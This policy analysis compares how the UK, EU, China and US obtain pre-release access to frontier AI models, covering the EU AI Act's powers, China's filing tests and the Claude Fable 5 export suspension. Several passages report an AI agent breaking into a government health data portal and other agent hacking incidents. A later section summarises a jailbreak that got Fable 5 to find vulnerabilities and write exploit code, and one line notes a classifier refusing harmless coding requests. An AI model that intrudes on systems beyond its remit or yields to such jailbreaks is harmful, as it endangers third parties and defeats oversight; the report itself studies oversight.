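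The British government played down the problem in public. A spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and cited GPT-6 Astra.

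De Zoete's argument works for tracking general progress. If two companies' models have similar hacking abilities, testing one gives the government a good idea of what is coming, but it cannot show whether the other company's safeguards work. Anthropic also presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity, two areas in which the British institute specialises.

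OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the report. Neither company has confirmed that the White House's request was why the UK did not receive Mythos 5.1, though the timing and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government make it likely. Enikos describes the companies as having to choose between refusing a well-resourced testing partner and angering the White House. Anthropic had particular reason to avoid angering the White House after the export order of June.

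### What has happened since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give the British institute early access without running into trouble with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account, which says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

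Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the reversal, so the institute waited considerably longer for that model.

There is good evidence that Britain continued to test new OpenAI models. OpenAI said that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. The institute ran the model on Zero Energy with the model's safeguards disabled, so it had more access than an ordinary account provides. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has publicly confirmed that the UK ever received Mythos 5.1. The institute plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which may show whether its access to Anthropic's models has recovered.

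Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access. They recommend that it do more work that doesn't require access, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This would make the institute more resilient, but it would not replace early tests of the most dangerous models. A British law could require companies to share their models, but an American company might then face conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

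### Access for other countries

Few other governments are known to have tested a leading closed model before release. Singapore's institute took part in Google's double-blind tests, but the model was already public. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, though this doesn't necessarily give it early access to particular models. The EU can demand access by law, but it may get less voluntary access than the UK because developers are reluctant to deal with a regulator. RUSI adds that the EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" that outside evaluators should get.

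Organisations in other countries have more often received access as users. Anthropic offers its Mythos models to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own systems. On 2 June 2026 it announced wider access, including for European organisations. Ten days later the US export order cut them off. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Such access helps a bank or power company defend itself, but gives its government little information about what the model could do for an attacker.

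Countries without early access still face the risks. Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Australia belongs to the testing network, and a warning from another member about how such agents behave could have helped it. The network could arrange such warnings even if developers refuse to let it share complete results.

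RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push other countries towards building their own or relying on open ones. It cites Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Governments can also test open models without permission from a developer or from Washington. In a statement of research priorities, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries put open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). An institute that can test only open models may therefore learn about a dangerous ability up to a year after a closed model first had it.

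## Where is government access already required by law?

When Anthropic left the British institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, the institute had no legal claim to the model. The European Union and China have laws that go further, but they impose different duties, which news reports often confuse:

- Under a duty to notify, a developer must tell the government that a model exists or is on its way, and may have to send documents about it. Officials learn what is coming but do not get to use the model.
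- Under a duty to give access on demand, the developer must open the model to officials when they ask. They may never ask, and the developer can release the model without waiting for them.
- Under a duty to pass a government test, the developer may not launch until officials have examined the model or service and accepted it.

The EU already has comparable rules for other products. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the largest online platforms must undergo audits that give auditors access to source code, and that high-risk medical devices need an outside assessment. The assessment must be complete before the manufacturer can sell the device, while platforms stay online during their audits.

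| Regime | Must the developer notify? | Must it give access on demand? | Must it pass a government test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes | No |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Yes | Yes, during inspections | Yes, in practice |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No |

The table leaves out the United States, where the federal testing agreements are voluntary.

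### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm across the EU. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

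The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic computer calculations). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If the Commission does not, the AI Office could have to supervise far more models than it can examine.

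Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, they must do so within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. The AI Office may therefore learn about a model months before its release, but the notification does not let anyone test it.

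### The Commission's powers, article by article

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to check whether the provider is complying. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model and its training.

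**Article 92: evaluation.** According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- The information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to show whether the provider is complying with the Act.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. This is a formal warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.

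The Office can use the compliance route for any general-purpose model, but it can investigate systemic risk only in models classified as having systemic risk. The wording suggests that it can begin an investigation without an alert. It must always consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent.

AI Office staff can carry out the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it, including members of the scientific panel. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), the kind of connection that customers' software uses, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

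Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article uses the word "request" throughout, so the Commission does not switch a model off itself. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

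Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and experts who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether the AI Office could send it confidential test results on this basis.

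A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request for information or fails to carry out a measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* limits the fine to 3% of turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which it might consider affordable if an evaluation threatened an important product. But the Commission could then ask it to withdraw the model, and could fine it separately for refusing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

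### How deep the access can go

The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), mention a model's weights, although Article 92 does not. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* confirms that the rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

Under the rules, the access may include:

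- APIs and internal access, up to every level that the provider gives its own employees
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

The Commission can therefore ask for anything from black-box to white-box access, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. White-box access would be deeper than any access a government is publicly known to have received from a leading developer. The list does not mention helpful-only models, but the Commission could probably request one if the provider's employees can use it. The rules do not clearly require a provider to make one if none exists. A provider might also argue in court that requesting weights goes beyond what Article 92 allows.

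The rules address some practical problems that voluntary agreements often leave unresolved. The Commission's decision must set a deadline and may set minimum connection speeds, to stop a provider from complying by offering an account too slow to use. Providers must also remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret. But if an agent attacked an outside system while those logs were off, investigators would have to rely on the Commission's own logs.

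Finding suitable experts may be difficult because many people with experience testing frontier models got it by working for or with the developers. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment.

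Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It generally has five years from the infringement to impose the fine, and a request for model access restarts that period. These timescales suit disputes about past conduct better than decisions about a model that is about to be released.

### Why this is not approval before release

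Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* notes that the EU AI Act does not require companies to submit models for government review before launch. But Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This may be correct, because Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models already on the market. The Commission chooses whether to evaluate a model, the provider can normally sell it in the meantime, and a good result does not lead to a certificate.

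The EU considered giving officials a larger role. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft of the code of practice asked companies to ensure independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The final code relies on outside evaluators that the developer appoints. Even the draft would not have created a licensing requirement, because signing the code is voluntary.

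In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. This is the closest it has to a power to block a release. The Commission needs evidence that appears to show an infringement of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A model can go on sale unless the Commission acts.

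It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model is on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in the New Indian Express reports that the Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

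The duty to notify partly supports the Commission's view, since it applies while a model is still in development. But Regnier's answer covers only models that have already caused trouble. If a provider refused to give officials access to a model that had caused no trouble a month before launch, it could make a serious argument based on the exemption. The Commission may therefore still need the provider's cooperation for the early testing that governments find most useful.

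### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical dialogues, which it held with providers in the year before its enforcement powers began. It says it may use formal powers if those talks are not enough. According to AP, it was adding 38 staff as enforcement started. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites those companies to report suspected infringements by the model's provider, and their reports could give the Office grounds to investigate.

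The AI Office's first formal step was a round of information requests in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

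Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's Polish report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

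Several of the safety questions are directly relevant to access agreements. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the Commission asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. It also asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. Officials could learn more from the answers about private access agreements than the public has ever known.

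The document was titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 provides for fines when a provider of a general-purpose model fails to comply with an Article 91 request, and it makes no exception for simple requests. By contrast, companies need not answer simple requests about certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, although they can be fined for a misleading reply.

The Commission's public tone hardened after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that AI providers should get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. In the German article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

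In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that links these requests to the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described may well be the August ones, since they cover the same subjects.

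If the replies are also insufficient, the compliance condition in Article 92 would be met and the Office could demand access to the models. No such demand has been publicly announced. The EU waited months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, a delay that The New Indian Express links to the US export controls of June. An EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again. Most of the delay probably came before the Commission could enforce the rules, so it does not show that the powers have failed. But a right of access under EU law may be hard to use when the provider's own government forbids the provider to share the model, and it may not apply at all to a model that the provider keeps off the European market.

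Staffing is another limit. The AI Office had about 125 employees in October, which Benifei considers far too few. The drafters of the safety code had recommended 200 people to implement the Act, with 100 in the AI safety unit. The Commission also has political reasons to move carefully. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine against Google under a different law. Researchers and campaign groups have still urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape the years that follow.

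### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance another way.

A signatory must have a safety framework that describes how it manages systemic risks. It must complete the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing a model on the market. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before release and decide for itself whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on the model, but the code does not require the signatory to wait for the Office's approval.

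The risk assessment includes tests by outsiders. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices, which require qualified independent evaluators to test models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer should provide:

- adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, token probabilities and the chain of thought
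- the version or versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists
- information about the model, its training data and earlier test results
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, usually at least 20 business days
- enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, with engineers to help fix faults.

The developer must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. After release, it should also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of its model, so they can look for problems the earlier tests missed.

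These terms are much better than many evaluators have received in practice, but Charnock and colleagues criticise the undefined standard of "appropriate" access. Under that standard, a developer could argue that an ordinary account is appropriate for a particular test, and an evaluator that wanted gradients would have no right of its own to demand them.

One of the two exceptions to external testing lets a developer skip it if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the process. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this comparison includes benchmark performance. The exception makes sense for a small update but is harder to justify for a model with new abilities, which the benchmarks may not measure.

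The other exception applies when a developer has searched early enough and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are few qualified evaluators, so developers might use this exception often, particularly for biological or chemical risks.

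The AI Office has started to fill in some of the missing detail. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts for a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. Virkkunen said the August requests came with guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. With steps like these, the Office could gradually turn "appropriate access" into a definite standard, although the code would remain voluntary.

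None of this gives a government access to a model. The evaluators work by agreement with the developer, and officials learn the results mainly from the developer's report. A body such as UK AISI could presumably serve as an outside evaluator, but the developer would still choose whether to invite it.

### China's assessment and filing system

China comes closest to requiring a government test before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. Companies that use a model only for research or internal work are exempt. An app that relies on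 another company's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the local authorities.

The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. It submits its user agreement, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security assessment. It also supplies accounts or an interface through which officials can question the service. The provincial office reviews the application and sends it to the CAC, which makes the final decision.

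Under this procedure, a provider in practice has to wait for the regulator to accept its filing before it can offer the service to the public, and officials can ask for changes first. The Interim Measures do not call this a licence, and the Chinese term for it means "filing". The Measures also require providers to give access on demand. During an inspection, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give officials technical support. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

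A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, TC260-003, shows what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, as well as terrorism and pornography
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets
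- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- unreliable answers in services where accuracy is especially important, such as medical information.

The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

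The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or almost one per working day. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the work involved is very different, since a chatbot can answer 1,000 questions in a few hours, while a serious test of hacking or biology can take specialists weeks.

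The Chinese assessment mainly checks whether a public service produces forbidden content, while tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for a determined attacker. A model that could break into a company's network might easily pass the Chinese assessment if its public version refused such requests.

The pass marks also suit content control better than the prevention of rare disasters. If a service wrongly answers 5% of dangerous questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 versions of a question has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). A regulator can manage an occasional offensive reply, but one correct answer about making a weapon could cause serious harm.

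China's experience shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping companies from releasing them. It provides much less evidence that officials could do the same with thorough tests of frontier models, because such tests would need scarcer specialists, deeper access and far more time for each model.

### The promised British law

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the new government said it would seek to legislate. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the British institute more independence from ministers. The government has not introduced such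 a bill.

UK AISI therefore has none of the Commission's powers. It cannot require a developer to:

- tell it that a new model is coming
- hand over documents or internal test results
- provide the model at all, or a version without safeguards
- allow a minimum period for testing
- fix a problem, delay a release or withdraw a product.

It cannot fine anyone either. Other British regulators can investigate some uses of AI. For example, Ofcom has powers over online services and the Information Commissioner's Office has powers over personal data. These powers are not designed for testing a frontier model's ability to hack or help build weapons.

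The British institute has nevertheless published more detailed tests of frontier models than the EU AI Office. The EU safety code's drafters credit the institute with recruiting technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no regulation to enforce. It approached candidates directly, paid more than the government normally does and hired quickly, and the drafters urged the Commission to do the same. A British law would give legal powers to a body that already has the staff to use them. But if the people testing their models could fine them for what the tests revealed, developers might become more guarded, as they already are with the AI Office.

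## Will the United States make pre-release access mandatory?

Unlike Britain, the United States has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market, but no US law requires developers to submit one for testing. Executive Order 14409 asks them to do so voluntarily. The latest bill that would compel them went to two House committees in November 2026, less than two months before the end of that Congress. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so a legal duty is unlikely before 2027. Developers may feel obliged to cooperate well before that, because the government can pressure them in other ways.

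### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. NIST, which contains CAISI, is only one of the bodies they must consult. CAISI signed the testing agreements with developers, but the order's text in the Federal Register never mentions it, so it has no formal role of its own.

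The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it.

The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. It is less clear who decides whether a particular model has passed it, because the clause about the director refers to the threshold, while a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies. The NSA will probably make that decision too, since few other agencies could run a classified hacking benchmark. The NSA would then write the standard, apply it and keep it secret, and the order provides no appeal. It may also want to use the model for its own spying.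 These are serious weaknesses, but under the order a designation only makes a model eligible for voluntary review and cannot block its release.

The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press accounts often misstate this timing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes access for up to 30 days "before release". Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 91 days before the public release. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, access would begin on 2 October, a month after the banks received the model.

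The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would comply with the order. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, sets a minimum of 20 business days, which is about as long as the order's 30 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

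Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from citing the order as a reason to hold back a model, but Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority the law already gives each agency. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports against Anthropic.

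### The exemption for open-weight models

The order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models, but the unpublished framework reportedly does. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported in August that American companies' open-weight models were exempt. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, also reports the exemption and suggests that its likely aim was to help the United States compete with China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop open models, reportedly attended the White House meeting on the framework.

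The exemption has some logic. If American developers had to wait a month while Chinese ones did not, users could download the Chinese models instead. Officials can also test an open model as soon as it comes out, without asking anyone. However, the exemption removes review where a mistake is hardest to correct. A developer can repair a closed model's safeguards or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A test before release is therefore the last chance to keep a dangerous open model from spreading.

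Open models tend to trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so officials will often have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model first. That gives them time to prepare defences, but no say in whether the open version comes out. The exemption also puts the burden of review on very few companies. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms.

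### How a voluntary scheme can bind

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first eight weeks after the order as a period of informal pressure, in which developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The government has at least three ways to make resisting worse for them.

The federal government can also encourage developers to accept testing through what it buys. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the memorandum directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. A government test would be an obvious way to show this,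 so a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to accept one even if no contract requires it.

The government can also affect sales to other customers. Before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, which Lawfare called legally dubious. Other developers could see how much business they might lose from a single decision, although nothing suggests that the department was punishing a refusal to test.

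Under the order, officials also help choose the trusted partners that receive a covered model early. In a similar case in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

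Private customers may also press developers to have models reviewed by the government before release. After the Fable 5 suspension, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool that relied on the models and to consider substitutes. Before building on a new model, a company that has been through such a suspension might ask its supplier whether the government has reviewed the model. There is no evidence yet that such requests are common.

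The third source of pressure is the government's power to restrict a product under laws written for other purposes. The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest example.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive work. The Commerce Department's directive reached the company on 12 June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

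The concern came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results. If the results are correct, the government withdrew an American product over something that users could still do with Kimi K2.7.

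The directive was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need.

The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, addresses the risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country, which Mondaq describes as unprecedented for a control on these grounds.

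The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it involves a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a model involves a release, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, source code or design. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access.

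The government's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export. On this reading, the department exceeded its authority, at least for users inside the country. An analysis in Lawfare, written before the letter was public, called the order's legal framework plausible on its face.

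Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide. In that case, another developer that received such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before the one with more because the government trusted the customers who would use it.

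Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The executive order had ruled out using its framework to require approval, but Anthropic needed the government's approval to put its model back on sale.

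Anthropic also promised the government more access than before. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would provide early access to the model and its safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a significant allocation of computing. It would also notify officials of serious jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing. Some of this continued earlier work, so the directive does not fully explain the promises. But the company made them in the announcement that reported the end of the controls, and it is reasonable to think the dispute influenced them.

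A compulsory test before release would probably not have prevented the suspension. The US and UK governments had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, and none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the department that had ordered the suspension. There was no agreed way to judge a flaw found after launch.

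Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale would be useful in a law, since officials would have to explain why a particular flaw justified a recall. A government would want to set the scale itself, or at least check it, because the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge.

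### What the bills would require

The table compares the order with the main proposals in Congress. A dash stands where no clear detail was available.

| Measure | Who tests | Access owed | Time limit | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026, in force) | Federal agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | None, since access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Nothing in the order |
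| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | A new programme in the Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and design details, on request | — | Failure to take part or to supply the material |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Private verification bodies that CAISI licenses | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Independent auditors | — | — | — |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The NSA | The model, with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days | An unfinished review within the time limit, or failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |

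Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would give the government the deepest access. Biometric Update reports that developers would have to hand over a model's weights and training data when officials asked, and that releasing a model as open source would count as deploying it. The bill's text, on Congress.wiki, forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with these duties. Under the provisions on developers' duties, a company that supplied everything on time could apparently release its model even if the tests went badly.

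The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, which Biometric Update considers enough to hurt even the largest companies. But for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a year of minimum fines would total $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue. A court could impose more, but a company with a very profitable model might risk the minimum fine.

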